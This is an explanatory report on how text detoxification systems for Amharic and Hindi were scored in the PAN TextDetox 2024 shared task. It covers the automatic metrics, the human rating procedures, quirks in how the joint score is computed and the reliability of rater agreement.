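# Human evaluation of text detoxification in Amharic, Hindi and other low-resource languages

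## What is text detoxification, and how is it scored?

Text detoxification is the automatic rewriting of abusive text into fluent, non-toxic text with the same meaning. It is a form of text style transfer, in which a program changes the style of a text (from informal to formal, for instance) but not its content. Social platforms mostly block abusive messages, whereas a detoxification system proposes a neutral wording that still conveys what the writer had to say. In an example from PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2024* (2024), the task page for a competition, "what a chicken cr*p excuse for a reason" becomes "what a bad excuse for a reason".

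That competition, TextDetox 2024, is the main source of evidence on how people judge such rewrites in Amharic and Hindi. It was a shared task, in which the organisers gave every team the same sentences and scored all the outputs in the same way. It ran at PAN, a text forensics lab within the European evaluation conference CLEF, and covered English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Arabic, Hindi, Ukrainian, Russian and Amharic. The organisers included only explicit toxicity, meaning obscene or rude words in a sentence that also has some neutral content. They left out sarcasm, passive aggression and direct hatred of a group, because rewording such a text rarely makes its intent harmless.

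### People's posts and models' output

Researchers use the word "detoxification" in two settings. In one, a system rewrites a toxic post or comment written by a person. *Multilingual and Explainable Text Detoxification with Parallel Corpora* (Dementieva, Babakov and colleagues, 2024) argues that platforms should suggest such rewrites, not impose them. In the other, developers want a language model to produce less toxic text. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (Protasov, Babakov and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each: a streaming service that softens abusive words so that children can watch, and a guard against abusive replies from a customer-support chatbot.

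Rewriting toxic text and keeping a model from generating it need different measurements. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) treats toxic-to-neutral rewriting and toxic generation as separate tasks with separate datasets. To test generation, researchers give a model the opening of a text and measure how toxic its continuations are. The continuations have no original message whose meaning they must preserve, so preserved meaning cannot be scored. If a second system rewrites a chatbot's draft before anyone sees it, the task is rewriting, and preserved meaning needs to be scored again. The Amharic and Hindi evidence mostly concerns rewriting text written by people, and its toxic sentences come from tweets and other social-media posts.

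### Three criteria and their automatic measures

*Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2024* (Dementieva, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2024) sets three conditions that a good rewrite must meet together: a style classifier must label it non-toxic, its similarity to the source must reach a threshold, and so must its fluency. The thresholds depend on the application. The competition's organisers set none, and instead scored every output from 0 to 1 on each of the three criteria.

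Style transfer accuracy (STA) is the score for toxicity removal. To compute it automatically, the organisers fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual language model, to distinguish toxic from neutral text, using 5,000 labelled examples per language, half of them toxic. The automatic STA is the probability the classifier assigns to an output being neutral. It does not account for how toxic the original was.

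Content similarity (SIM) measures how well the rewrite preserves the original's meaning. A second model, LaBSE, turns each sentence into an embedding, a long list of numbers that can be treated as a direction in space. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar directions. Automatic SIM is the cosine of the angle between the embeddings of the toxic original and the rewrite, so an exact copy scores 1.

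Fluency (FL) is meant to score how readable and correct the language is. In 2024 the organisers measured it with ChrF, which compares the output with a person's detoxified version of the same sentence, called the reference. ChrF cuts both texts into short runs of characters, then combines the share of the output's runs that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's runs that appear in the output. A fluent sentence therefore gets a low score if its wording differs from the reference. Earlier detoxification studies had used classifiers that recognise grammatical sentences. The organisers switched because a 2022 study of detoxification metrics had found that comparisons with a reference agreed well with human judgement.

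The joint score, J, multiplies the three numbers for each sentence and then averages over the test set:

J = (1/n) × Σ STA(yᵢ) × SIM(xᵢ, yᵢ) × ChrF(rᵢ, yᵢ)

Here n is the number of test sentences, xᵢ is a toxic sentence, yᵢ is the system's rewrite and rᵢ is the human reference. The organisers' own formula has xᵢ in the last term too, although ChrF compares the output with the reference. Suppose a system turns the example sentence into "that is a poor reason", and the classifier gives this a 0.9 probability of being neutral. If the embedding similarity is 0.8 and the overlap with the reference is 0.5, the sentence contributes 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36.

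A product of fractions is normally low, so a decent rewrite like this one can get a low score although the plain average of its three numbers is 0.73. The highest automatic J of any 2024 submission was 0.355 in Hindi and 0.378 in Amharic, but these scores don't mean that about a third of the rewrites were good.

J is a product because each criterion alone is easy to satisfy. A system that copies its input keeps the meaning perfectly, and one that answers every insult with the same polite sentence removes all toxicity. Both could still get a good average, but a product falls towards zero when any one factor does. In the Hindi results, for example, a simple program that deletes listed swear words scored 0.974 on automatic SIM and 0.706 on ChrF but only 0.146 on automatic STA. The average of those scores is 0.61, while the program's automatic J was about 0.10.

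J multiplies the three scores for each sentence before averaging across sentences, and this order affects the result. For example, if two sentences have perfect ChrF, but one has an STA of 0.9 and a SIM of 0.1 and the other has the reverse, each product is 0.09, so J is 0.09. Averaging each criterion first and then multiplying would give 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, even though each sentence scored badly on one criterion. For the same reason, readers can't recompute a published J exactly from the three average scores printed beside it.

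The drawback is that a fault in any one measure affects J, and the 2024 measures had faults, some of them worst in Hindi and Amharic. The organisers expected this and wrote on their task page that "human judgement is still the best for the final decision". They based the final ranking on human raters, who scored a sample of the outputs for the same three qualities. Multiplying the raters' scores gives a human J. Automatic J and human J have the same formula and range, but they are based on different evidence, so 0.6 on one does not correspond to 0.6 on the other.

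### What "low-resource" means for Hindi and Amharic

In this field, a low-resource language is one with little labelled data and few tools for the task, however many people speak it. Hindi has hundreds of millions of speakers, but the list of toxic Hindi words that the organisers compiled from openly available sources had 133 entries. The Amharic list had 245 and the English list 3,390. A year later, *Overview of the Multilingual Text Detoxification Task at PAN 2025* (Dementieva, Protasov and colleagues, 2025) reported the same number of entries for each language as before.

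Word lists are only a rough measure of how well resourced a language is. The German list had 247 entries and the Russian list had 141,000, partly because a list has to include the many inflected forms of each word. Training data is a better measure. Teams could train on 11,939 pairs of toxic and detoxified sentences in English and 8,500 in Russian. For each of the other seven languages, the organisers supplied no pairs until the test phase, when they supplied 400. German was as short of pairs as Hindi, so whether a language counts as low-resource depends on the task as well as the language.

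Amharic, with 1,000 pairs, has more detoxification data than many languages. *Text Detoxification in isiXhosa and Yorùbá* (2026) notes a marked lack of detoxification corpora for African languages. Tatar had no human-written parallel dataset until 2025, according to *The Tatoxa System for Text Detoxification in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

### The test sentences and the people who rewrote them

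For each of the nine languages, the organisers assembled 1,000 pairs of a toxic sentence and its human reference. They released 400 of these for development and kept 600 for testing. Most sentences are about 5 to 20 words long.

The Hindi sentences come from HASOC, a 2019 collection of hostile social-media posts. The organisers took 2,328 posts labelled "profane" or "offensive", and a hate-speech researcher judged that a non-toxic version was possible for only 1,007 of them. Two native speakers, a researcher in language technology and an undergraduate with some knowledge of machine learning, then wrote the references. They worked from 24 model rewrites that two other native speakers had checked.

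The Amharic sentences are tweets that earlier studies had labelled offensive. After a trial round of 125 tweets, two university lecturers in computer science reviewed 2,995 and rewrote those they considered detoxifiable, producing 1,000 pairs. They set a tweet aside if it was hate speech, if it was not offensive after all, or if they could not decide. In both languages, more than half of the candidate posts were left out of the test, so the scores cover only the posts that two people thought they could detoxify.

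Each language had two writers, but only one of them rewrote any given sentence, and experts and native speakers then reviewed the finished pairs. For each Hindi or Amharic test sentence, ChrF therefore compares every system's output with one person's rewrite, and the writers' choices vary a good deal. In the organisers' sample Hindi pair, an obscene word for a group of people becomes simply "people". In the Amharic sample, the writer replaces "you trash" with "you are not a good person" and keeps the rest of the message, that the speaker does not want to see the other person now. Another writer could reasonably have dropped the insult altogether.

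Writers in Hindi and Amharic often detoxified text by deleting the toxic phrase. In their dataset paper, Dementieva and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify the edits in all the pairs. By its classification, the Hindi writers deleted 47% of toxic phrases and rephrased 44%, while the Amharic writers deleted 45% and rephrased 44%. In English, 27% were deleted and 60% rephrased. References produced mostly by deletion favour systems that also mostly delete, at least under ChrF. When the organisers commissioned references for new languages in 2025, they told the writers to delete only as a last resort.

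### Four baselines

A score of 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing what a trivial method would get. The organisers ran four simple systems, or baselines, alongside the teams' entries.

The Duplicate baseline returns the toxic sentence unchanged. Delete removes every word that appears in the language's list of toxic words, which has 133 entries for Hindi. Backtranslation translates the sentence into English with NLLB, an open translation model, detoxifies it with a model trained on the large English dataset, and translates the result back. Either translation can lose some of the meaning. The fourth baseline, mT5, is a multilingual text-generation model that the organisers fine-tuned on the 400 development pairs from each language.

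| Baseline | Automatic J, English | Automatic J, Hindi | Automatic J, Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.217 |
| Delete | 0.447 | 0.105 | 0.270 |
| Backtranslation | 0.506 | 0.104 | 0.075 |
| mT5 | 0.418 | 0.170 | 0.157 |

The English column ranks the systems sensibly, with the untouched sentences far below everything else. In Amharic, however, leaving the sentences unchanged scores higher than either of the two neural baselines. The Amharic output of mT5 did well on the toxicity classifier (0.836) but shared few character sequences with the references (0.270), whereas an unchanged sentence has perfect similarity and already contains most of the words that the reference writer kept. These results are only grounds for suspecting the metric, and testing it requires human scores for the same outputs and a way to compare the two sets of scores.

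### Comparing two rankings

Researchers usually make that comparison with Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. It replaces each score by its rank and measures how well the two sets of ranks agree. Identical orders give 1, exactly reversed orders give −1, and unrelated orders give a value near 0. Without ties the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is now the number of items in the ranking and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Raters scored three of the baselines, all except Duplicate. In Hindi the order by automatic J is mT5, Delete, Backtranslation. By human J it is Delete (0.653), mT5 (0.601), Backtranslation (0.326). Two systems have swapped places, so the squared differences are 1, 1 and 0, and ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. With three systems a single swap halves the coefficient, which is a reason for caution with any correlation over a short list.

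Protasov and colleagues chose Spearman's coefficient because it measures only whether one score tends to rise when the other does. The scores don't need to share a scale or have a linear relationship, which suits a comparison between a classifier's probability and a rater's "yes" or "no".

The same coefficient can be calculated for whole systems or for single outputs. A system-level correlation, as in the Hindi example, compares the order of the systems and is useful for choosing the best one. To judge whether a particular rewrite is good enough to show to a user, the sentence-level correlation is more relevant, because it compares scores for single outputs. Metrics usually do worse at the sentence level, since averaging over many sentences evens out their errors on single ones. Sentence-level data also has many ties, because a rater's answer can take only two or three values. Tied items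 share the average of their ranks, and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two lists of ranks.

### From 2022 to 2026

The first shared task on detoxification, RUSSE 2022, covered only Russian. TextDetox 2024 followed, with results presented at the CLEF conference that September. Its test phase ranked 31 submissions automatically, but human raters scored only the 17 teams that confirmed their participation. Two of those teams had worked only on English and Russian, so for Hindi and Amharic the raters scored 15 submissions, three baselines and the human references. Most teams either prompted a large language model such as LLaMa-3 or GPT-3.5 or fine-tuned a smaller multilingual one. Their scores are good evidence about the evaluation but a poor guide to what a current model could do, because those models are now far behind the best available.

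TextDetox 2025 extended the test to 15 languages by adding Italian, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Tatar and Hinglish, the mixture of Hindi and English common on Indian social media. The test phase had 26 submissions. The organisers revised all three automatic measures. They published a ranking from an LLM judge, a large language model that scores outputs, instead of a second ranking by human raters.

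PAN did not continue the task in 2026. The call for participation (Potthast, 2026, in *PAN @ CLEF 2026*) lists five tasks, including ones on watermarking and the detection of AI-written text, but none on detoxification. The TextDetox project page also lists no edition after 2025. The human scores from 2024 are therefore still the series' most recent for Amharic and Hindi.

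## What do raters decide, and how do their answers become a score?

The raters in TextDetox 2024 were paid workers on Toloka, a crowdsourcing platform where people do short online tasks for a few cents a page. For each language, the organisers drew 100 toxic sentences at random from the 600 in the test set, and raters judged every system's rewrite of each one. Protasov and colleagues count 16,600 pairs of an original and a rewrite across the nine languages. Hindi and Amharic each had 18 systems, which gave 1,800 pairs per language.

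The organisers set up a separate project for each question in each language, so raters judged offensiveness, meaning or fluency one at a time and never gave an overall verdict on a rewrite. The joint score is calculated from those separate answers, and some of the calculations have odd effects.

### Choosing and checking the raters

Dementieva and colleagues opened each project to workers who said they knew the language. Other accounts describe a stricter filter. Conference slides by Dementieva (2024), the lead organiser, list a language test among the quality checks, and Dementieva writes in a guest post on Toloka's blog, *Can LLMs eliminate toxicity in human and AI-generated content?*, that only native speakers took part. For Hindi and Amharic, the safest conclusion is that the raters at least said they spoke the language.

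Candidates first did 20 training tasks with known answers and explanatory feedback, then an exam of 10 more. They had to score at least 65% on each, which meant at least seven right answers on the exam. Someone guessing at random on yes-or-no questions would pass the exam about 17% of the time, and both stages about 2% of the time. Most guessers would therefore fail, but a candidate could pass with up to a third of the 30 tasks wrong.

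The organisers kept checking raters during the real work by mixing in control tasks whose answers they already knew. A rater whose accuracy on these fell below 65% had to retake the exam. Anyone who finished three pages in a row in under 15 seconds each got a permanent ban. Skipping three pages also led to a ban.

The organisers' overview reproduces Toloka's settings pages for English, which differ slightly from the written rules. For the toxicity question, for example, the pass mark was 75%, and finishing a page in under 20 seconds counted as suspiciously fast. The pages cover a batch labelled "golden pairs", presumably the human references. Three raters judged each item, and between 11 and 17 people worked on each question, for 3 to 5 US cents a page. The overview includes such pages only for English, so three raters per item is a reasonable guess for Hindi and Amharic.

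### The three questions

For toxicity, the rater sees the original and the rewrite and picks the more offensive text, or "none". The two texts appear in random order so that raters can't assume the first is the more offensive one. Picking the original counts as 1, "none" as 0.5, and the rewrite as 0. The human STA is the average over the sentences.

This judgement is relative, so a vote of 1 means that the rewrite is less offensive than the original, but it may still be offensive. The vote doesn't by itself show that the rewrite is safe. The "none" option receives 0.5 whether the two texts are equally offensive or both harmless.

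To judge meaning, the rater sees the original and then the rewrite, and answers yes (1) or no (0). The average of these answers is the human SIM. The question on the English page is "Do these two sentences mean the same thing?", but the short description there is about whether the meanings are close, which is a different standard. For instance, one example item on the page replaces a vulgar insult with "an unpleasant person". The meanings are close, but a strict rater could fairly answer no because the rewrite is much milder. The yes-or-no format also means that a rewrite that drops a minor detail must count as either perfect or a complete failure.

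For fluency, raters see sentences one at a time and decide whether each is intelligible and correct. They answer "yes" if it has at most small slips in punctuation or capital letters, "partially" if it has mistakes but is still understandable, and "no" if the mistakes make it hard to understand. These answers become ratings of 1, 0.5 and 0. The organisers then give each rewrite a score of 1 if its rating is at least as high as the original's and 0 if it is lower. Human FL is the share of rewrites that score 1.

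MERA, a Russian benchmark with a detoxification task, uses a similar rule in its automatic fluency score. Its documentation explains that users' posts already contain errors and that it would be unfair to expect a detoxification system to correct them. The drawback is that a garbled rewrite of a garbled post gets full marks, while a rewrite with one noticeable mistake gets none if the original was flawless.

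The rule hardly separates the systems in Hindi, where the Delete baseline and eight of the other 17 systems had a perfect human FL of 1.000. It did detect failures in Amharic. Team SINAI, which prompted GPT-3.5 to propose three rewrites and choose among them, had a human FL of 0.360, so raters found nearly two-thirds of its outputs less fluent than the original tweets.

### Combining the raters' answers

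When several raters judge the same pair, the organisers weight their answers by skill. On the English pages, a rater's skill is the percentage of correct answers on up to 15 recent training and control tasks. Suppose three raters with skills of 95%, 70% and 65% compare the meaning of two sentences, and only the first answers "yes". The weighted average is 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.70 + 0.65), or 0.41, compared with a plain average of 0.33.

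The organisers seem to have further reduced the answers on meaning and fluency to a single score of 0 or 1 per sentence, but kept the fractions for toxicity. In the published results, almost every human SIM and FL score is a whole number of hundredths, which is what averaging 100 such sentence scores would produce. Human STA scores take finer values, such as 0.938.

If the verdict on meaning was a vote weighted in this simple way, the weights made no difference whenever all three raters stayed above the 65% minimum. Any two of them had a combined weight of at least 1.30, and the third had at most 1.00, so the majority always won. A two-to-one vote therefore counted the same as a unanimous one. The final SIM does not show how often the raters split, so studies of reliability need the individual answers and an agreement coefficient.

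### Two ways of computing J

Automatic J multiplies the three scores for each sentence, then averages the products. Dementieva and colleagues describe human J as following the same formula, but judging from the published figures, it appears to be the product of the three averages.

The top Amharic entry, ZhongyuLuo, had human STA, SIM and FL scores of 0.875, 0.890 and 0.930. Their product is 0.724, which matches the human J in the results table. The same multiplication reproduces every other human J for Amharic and Hindi to within about 0.001. It does not reproduce automatic J. ZhongyuLuo's three automatic averages multiply to 0.090, but the published score is 0.095.

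Whether scores are averaged before or after they are multiplied matters when a system's faults tend to fall on the same sentences. Suppose two systems each rewrite ten sentences and always remove the toxicity. System A loses the meaning of two sentences and garbles the same two. System B loses the meaning of two sentences and garbles two others. Both systems average 0.8 for SIM and 0.8 for FL, so multiplying the averages gives each of them 0.64. Averaging the products gives A 0.8 and B 0.6, which are the shares of their rewrites without faults.

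Most users would prefer A, but the two get the same human J score. Human J multiplies the averages, which is accurate only if faults of different kinds occur independently. For ZhongyuLuo, 89 of the 100 rewrites passed on meaning and 93 on fluency, so between 82 and 89 passed on both. Multiplying the averages gives about 83. The next two Amharic entries were only 0.010 behind on human J, so calculating it sentence by sentence could change which system comes first.

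For the overall ranking, the organisers averaged human J over the nine languages and counted any language a team had skipped as zero. Team MarSanAI entered only English and Russian, where it scored 0.889 and 0.704, so its overall score was 0.177. A team's overall rank is therefore a poor guide to how well it did in any one language.

### What an unchanged copy earns

Raters never scored the Duplicate baseline, which copies the input unchanged, but the scoring rules imply that its human J should be about 0.5 × 1 × 1 = 0.5. Neither of two identical texts is more offensive, so human STA should be 0.5. They mean the same thing and are equally fluent, so SIM and FL should both be 1.

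That is a high score for unchanged text. Three of the 18 systems in Hindi and four in Amharic scored below it. Automatic J gives copies a much lower score, especially in Hindi, because the classifier still labels many of them toxic.

One entry came close to testing the prediction. For seven languages, the team Linguistic_Hygienist, listed in the results as gangopsa, used word statistics and grammatical rules to find toxic words and a language model to replace them. In Chinese, the method evidently found almost nothing to replace. The automatic SIM between its outputs and the originals was 0.999, and its automatic J of 0.069 matched the score PAN lists for the Duplicate baseline.

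Raters gave these near-copies an STA of 0.511 and a SIM of 1.000, almost exactly as predicted. Human FL was lower than expected, at 0.730, which brought human J down to 0.373. Even so, gangopsa finished above four other teams' systems and the Backtranslation baseline, which were all attempts to change the text.

An FL of 0.730 means that in 27% of pairs the near-copy received a lower fluency rating than the sentence it copied. Small changes in spacing or punctuation may explain some of these lower ratings. If they were mostly due to chance, raters should have scored the copy higher about as often as lower, so both sentences would have received the same rating in only about 46% of pairs.

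Chance errors of this kind affect some systems more than others. A faithful copy of an untidy post can be rated below the original by chance, but this cannot happen to a rewrite so clean that every rater answers "yes". This may explain part of the advantage that the human references in Chinese, with an FL of 0.970, had over the near-copies.

The Amharic entry mkrisnai, which prompted GPT-3.5 with examples, is a similar case. Its human scores were 0.515 for STA, 0.990 for SIM, 0.960 for FL and 0.489 for J, and that J is about what an unchanged copy should score. Raters seldom found its outputs less offensive than the originals, although the outputs were not exact copies, since their automatic SIM was 0.946. Three other Amharic entries scored lower.

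The half mark for "none" also affects systems that do change the text. If raters never found a rewrite more offensive than its original, a human STA of s means that they found a share of 2s − 1 less offensive. By this estimate the Delete baseline, with an STA of 0.661, improved only about 32% of the Amharic tweets, and mT5, with 0.893, improved about 79%. Delete nevertheless has the higher human J, because it almost never damages meaning or fluency. Counting "none" as 0 changes the picture considerably:

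| Amharic system | Human STA | Human J | Estimated J if "none" counted as 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZhongyuLuo | 0.875 | 0.724 | 0.62 |
| SomethingAwful | 0.801 | 0.714 | 0.54 |
| nlp_enjoyers | 0.863 | 0.697 | 0.59 |
| Delete | 0.661 | 0.628 | 0.31 |
| mT5 | 0.893 | 0.607 | 0.53 |
| mkrisnai | 0.515 | 0.489 | 0.03 |

Among all 18 systems, mT5 would rise from eleventh place to fourth and Delete would fall from eighth to fifteenth. The last column is an estimate, and it is somewhat too low for any system whose rewrites raters sometimes found more offensive than the originals. But the ranking clearly depends a good deal on the score given to an answer of "none".

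The half mark is arguably worth keeping, because some test sentences may not strike raters as offensive in the first place, and then even an excellent rewrite can only get "none". The Amharic human references had an STA of 0.935, which suggests that raters saw no improvement in up to about 13% of them, even though a university lecturer had written them to be less offensive. Scoring those pairs as 0 would lower every system's score because of the choice of sentence. Separate options for "both offensive" and "neither offensive" would have resolved the ambiguity with almost no extra work.

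### Five-point scales and larger samples

Other researchers have asked raters to score each rewrite on an absolute scale. Mukherjee, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Text Detoxification as Style Transfer in English and Hindi*, built a Hindi test set by translating 500 toxic English comments by hand. Language experts then rated the outputs of four systems on 50 random sentences in each language, giving scores from 1 to 5 for toxicity removal, content preservation and fluency.

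In Hindi, all four systems scored between 1.9 and 2.0 for toxicity removal and between 4.8 and 4.9 for content. Text that had barely changed would score poorly on removal and nearly perfectly on content, and the sample outputs fit that explanation. For one sentence, three systems returned the original unchanged and the fourth dropped a single word.

The automatic scores were very different. A toxicity classifier rated between 80% and 94% of the same systems' Hindi outputs as non-toxic, but it was right only 59.8% of the time on Hindi text. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that its machine-translated training data may be the cause. They also write that the human and automatic results mostly agree, but this is hard to accept for toxicity in Hindi.

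Under the TextDetox 2024 rules, outputs like these would probably get an STA only a little above 0.5, with SIM and FL close to 1. Their human J would then be somewhat over 0.5, which would put them in the lower half of the Hindi table but well above the bottom. The failure is obvious on the five-point scale, where an average of 1.9 means the experts still considered the text toxic.

It also captures degrees of damage. The experts gave Mukherjee and colleagues' version of Delete 3.9 for fluency in Hindi and 3.0 in English, against 4.8 and 4.9 for the best system in each language. The 2024 raters gave that year's Hindi Delete baseline a perfect FL score. The two versions used different word lists and were tested on different sentences, so the contrast is only suggestive. But a rule that marks a rewrite down only if it is less fluent than an already untidy post is bound to miss some of the damage.

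Raters using an absolute scale must share an idea of what separates a 2 from a 3, but one expert may reserve 5 for perfect text while another gives it freely. Picking the more offensive of two sentences requires no such common standard, so the pairwise question is better suited to crowd workers who have completed 20 training tasks. Mukherjee and colleagues describe their raters only as a group of experts and give no agreement coefficient, so it is unclear how consistently the raters used the scale. The toxicity scores of the four Hindi systems spanned just 0.1 of a point, so the scale could not separate them.

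The 2022 Russian shared task had a much larger sample. Protasov and colleagues report that its data cover 15 systems and 875 test sentences, rated for the same three qualities. That makes 13,125 rewrites, more than seven times as many as in Hindi or Amharic two years later. An average over 875 sentences has roughly a third of the sampling error of an average over 100, so the Russian data can reveal much smaller differences between systems.

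However, testing more sentences does not fix a flaw in the scoring rule. If a copy gets half marks on 100 sentences, it will also get half marks on 875, with less random variation. The 2022 Russian ratings also used a broader definition of toxicity than the 2024 ones. *Russian Texts Detoxification with Levenshtein Editing* (2022), a paper by a participant, quotes the organisers' definition of a toxic text as one containing "insults or obscene and rude words". A sentence with a plain insult and no swear word would be toxic by that definition but might not qualify for the 2024 test, so even the Russian scores from the two years are not directly comparable.

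## How reliable are raters of Amharic and Hindi?

The human scores in TextDetox 2024 are averages of votes, so they don't show how much the voters agreed. If two competent Amharic speakers often disagree about the same rewrite, a system's score depends partly on who happened to rate it. Dementieva and colleagues give no agreement coefficient for any of the nine languages. The evidence on reliability therefore comes from indirect signs in the published scores and from related studies in which annotators (people who label texts, whereas raters judge a system's output) classified abusive posts.

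### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same answer. With three raters, it is the share of pairs that agree, so an item counts as 1 if all three give the same answer, 1/3 if they split two to one, and 0 if all three differ. Some studies instead report full agreement, the share of items on which all raters agree. That share falls as more raters judge each item, even if they are just as careful.

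Neither figure allows for luck. Two people who toss coins to answer a yes-or-no question will agree half the time. Kappa coefficients subtract the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree only as often as chance would predict. Cohen's kappa compares two raters and calculates Pₑ from how often each of them uses each answer. Fleiss' kappa, which *HateBR* (2021) describes as an extension of Cohen's to larger groups, calculates Pₑ from everyone's answers pooled together. If a share p of the pooled answers are "yes" and the rest are "no", then Pₑ = p² + (1 − p)².

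Krippendorff's alpha is calculated from disagreement instead, as α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. For a yes-or-no question with no missing votes, it is almost identical to Fleiss' kappa. It is more useful when some raters skip items or when some disagreements are worse than others. On the fluency question, for instance, "yes", "partially" and "no" can be scored 1, 0.5 and 0. If alpha uses the squared distance between scores, "yes" against "no" counts four times as much as "yes" against "partially".

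### Agreement of 92% and a kappa of 0.16

All these coefficients are hard to interpret when nearly every answer is the same, as on the Amharic meaning question. Suppose two raters each judge 100 rewrites and each says "yes, the meaning is the same" 95 times:

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 91 | 4 |
| Rater A: no | 4 | 1 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 rewrites. But each says "yes" to 95% of them, so chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905 and κ = (0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.16. Alpha is also 0.16. If each rater had said "yes" to half the rewrites and they had agreed just as often, chance agreement would have been 0.5 and κ would have been 0.84.

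Critics of kappa consider the low value misleading. They argue that the raters agreed on nearly every item and that kappa is low only because the systems rarely failed. Kappa also makes studies hard to compare, since the same two raters would get a different value on a test set with more failures.

Several alternatives calculate chance agreement differently. Randolph's free-marginal kappa assumes a guesser picks every answer equally often, which gives 0.84 here. Kilem Gwet's AC1 assumes that people guess only on hard items and that such items are rare when one answer dominates. For two possible answers, its chance term is 2p(1 − p), or 0.095 here, so AC1 is (0.92 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.91.

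The bottom right of the table provides an argument for kappa. At least one rater objected to nine of the rewrites, but both objected to only one, so the ratings are little help in identifying which rewrites lost their meaning. AC1 can hide this problem. If two people each say "no" to a random 5% of items without reading them, they agree 90.5% of the time, which gives a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.90.

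Which coefficient is more useful depends on the purpose of the ratings. Raters who say "no" about equally often may be enough for estimating a system's average score, but to find the bad rewrites, they have to say "no" to the same ones. It would be clearest to report agreement separately for each answer. In the example, agreement is 96% for "yes" (2 × 91 out of 190 answers) and 20% for "no" (2 × 1 out of 10).

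Real data show the same effect. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), a study of how to model differences between annotators, lists figures for several collections. Annotators of GabHate, an English hate-speech collection, agreed unanimously more often than annotators of an Amharic tweet collection, but their kappa was lower. In GabHate, where about 9% of posts carry the hate label, all annotators agreed on 75% of posts and kappa was 0.28. The Amharic collection has a much more even mix of hateful, abusive and neutral tweets. All three annotators agreed on 53% of them, and kappa was 0.60.

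The study reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 for Amharic, which looks high. With three annotators and three labels, Fleiss' kappa cannot exceed the share of items on which all three annotators agree, which would be 0.53 here. Cohen's kappa is not bound by exactly the same limit.

Researchers often describe agreement coefficients in words, but they use different scales. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) calls its Fleiss' kappa of 0.50 "moderate" and a Cohen's kappa of 0.67 "substantial". On the scale in *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025), those values would be "fair" and "moderate", and anything below 0.40 is "poor". *A multilingual dataset for offensive language and hate speech detection* (2024), which covers Hausa, Yoruba and Igbo, set a minimum of 60%, which several of the Amharic results below would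 not have met.

### Traces of agreement in the 2024 scores

It is unclear whether the TextDetox organisers released the individual votes needed to calculate an agreement coefficient. The project's GitHub page, *Multilingual Text Detoxification*, lists a public repository of materials from the human evaluation. Dementieva and colleagues describe the published results as organised by team and language, and Protasov and colleagues describe human scores for each pair of texts. None of these descriptions mentions individual votes. The overview also doesn't give the number of people who rated Amharic or Hindi.

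The published scores do, however, show that each rewrite received three votes on toxicity. If each of 100 sentences gets three votes of 0, 0.5 or 1, the average must be a multiple of 1/600. When cut off after three decimals, it can only end in 0, 1, 3, 5, 6 or 8. All 38 human STA scores in the Hindi and Amharic tables, including those of the human references, end in one of these digits. If the last digits were random, the chance of that would be about four in a billion.

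Three raters almost certainly judged each Hindi and Amharic rewrite for toxicity. Their votes seem to have counted equally, although the overview describes weighting them by skill, which would have produced different digits from those in the reported scores. Unanimous votes could only give scores ending in 0 or 5, and many scores end in other digits, so the raters did not always agree.

The averages don't show how often the raters disagreed. The Hindi human references, for example, had an STA of 0.975, or 292.5 points out of 300. If no rater found a reference more offensive than the original, 15 of the 300 votes were "none". If those votes were unanimous on five sentences, Fleiss' kappa would be 1. If they were single dissenting votes on 15 different sentences, agreement would be 90%, slightly below the 90.5% expected by chance, and kappa would be −0.05. Either way, the raters were unanimous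 on at least 85 of the 100 sentences, but the published score is compatible with nearly any kappa.

The scores show that the raters weren't answering at random. On meaning, the Hindi raters gave the human references 0.990 and the weakest system 0.360, while the Amharic raters gave them 0.990 and 0.250. The votes can therefore separate very good systems from very bad ones, but smaller differences may still depend on who voted.

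### Amharic annotators, on Toloka and with training

The closest precedent for the Amharic ratings is *The 5Js in Ethiopia* (Ayele, Belay and colleagues, 2022), which used the same crowdsourcing platform, Toloka, two years earlier. Workers labelled Amharic tweets as hateful, offensive or normal. The tweets were about five violent or disputed events in Ethiopia, one each June from 2018 to 2022. Workers first trained on 20 tweets, and three workers labelled each tweet in the main task. One tweet on each page of 15 was a control with a known answer.

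The first trial, with 200 tweets and 14 workers, produced a Fleiss' kappa of 0.15. The researchers concluded from the answers to control tweets that some workers were probably using Google Translate to read the Amharic. They blocked these workers, individually warned four people and reminded the rest to read carefully. Kappa rose to 0.25 in a second trial and 0.34 in the main study. The researchers credit the blocking for the improvement, although many of the workers also changed between rounds.

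In total, 579 people in 27 countries took part, including 207 in Ethiopia, 197 in Pakistan and 65 in the United States. Pakistan has no large Amharic-speaking population, so the number of workers there fits the suspicion about translation software. The researchers barred 154 people from the project. When they limited the task to Ethiopia and the United Arab Emirates, nobody started it in two days. They then reopened it to self-declared Amharic speakers everywhere, and workers finished it in an hour and a half. A second attempt had the same result.

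On 801 of the 5,400 tweets, the three workers chose three different labels. A fourth person settled most of these cases, and the researchers dropped the other 134. Unanimous labels could also be wrong. In two of the published examples, all the workers chose "hate" for tweets that the researchers considered free of hateful content. Agreement coefficients can't detect errors that all the workers share.

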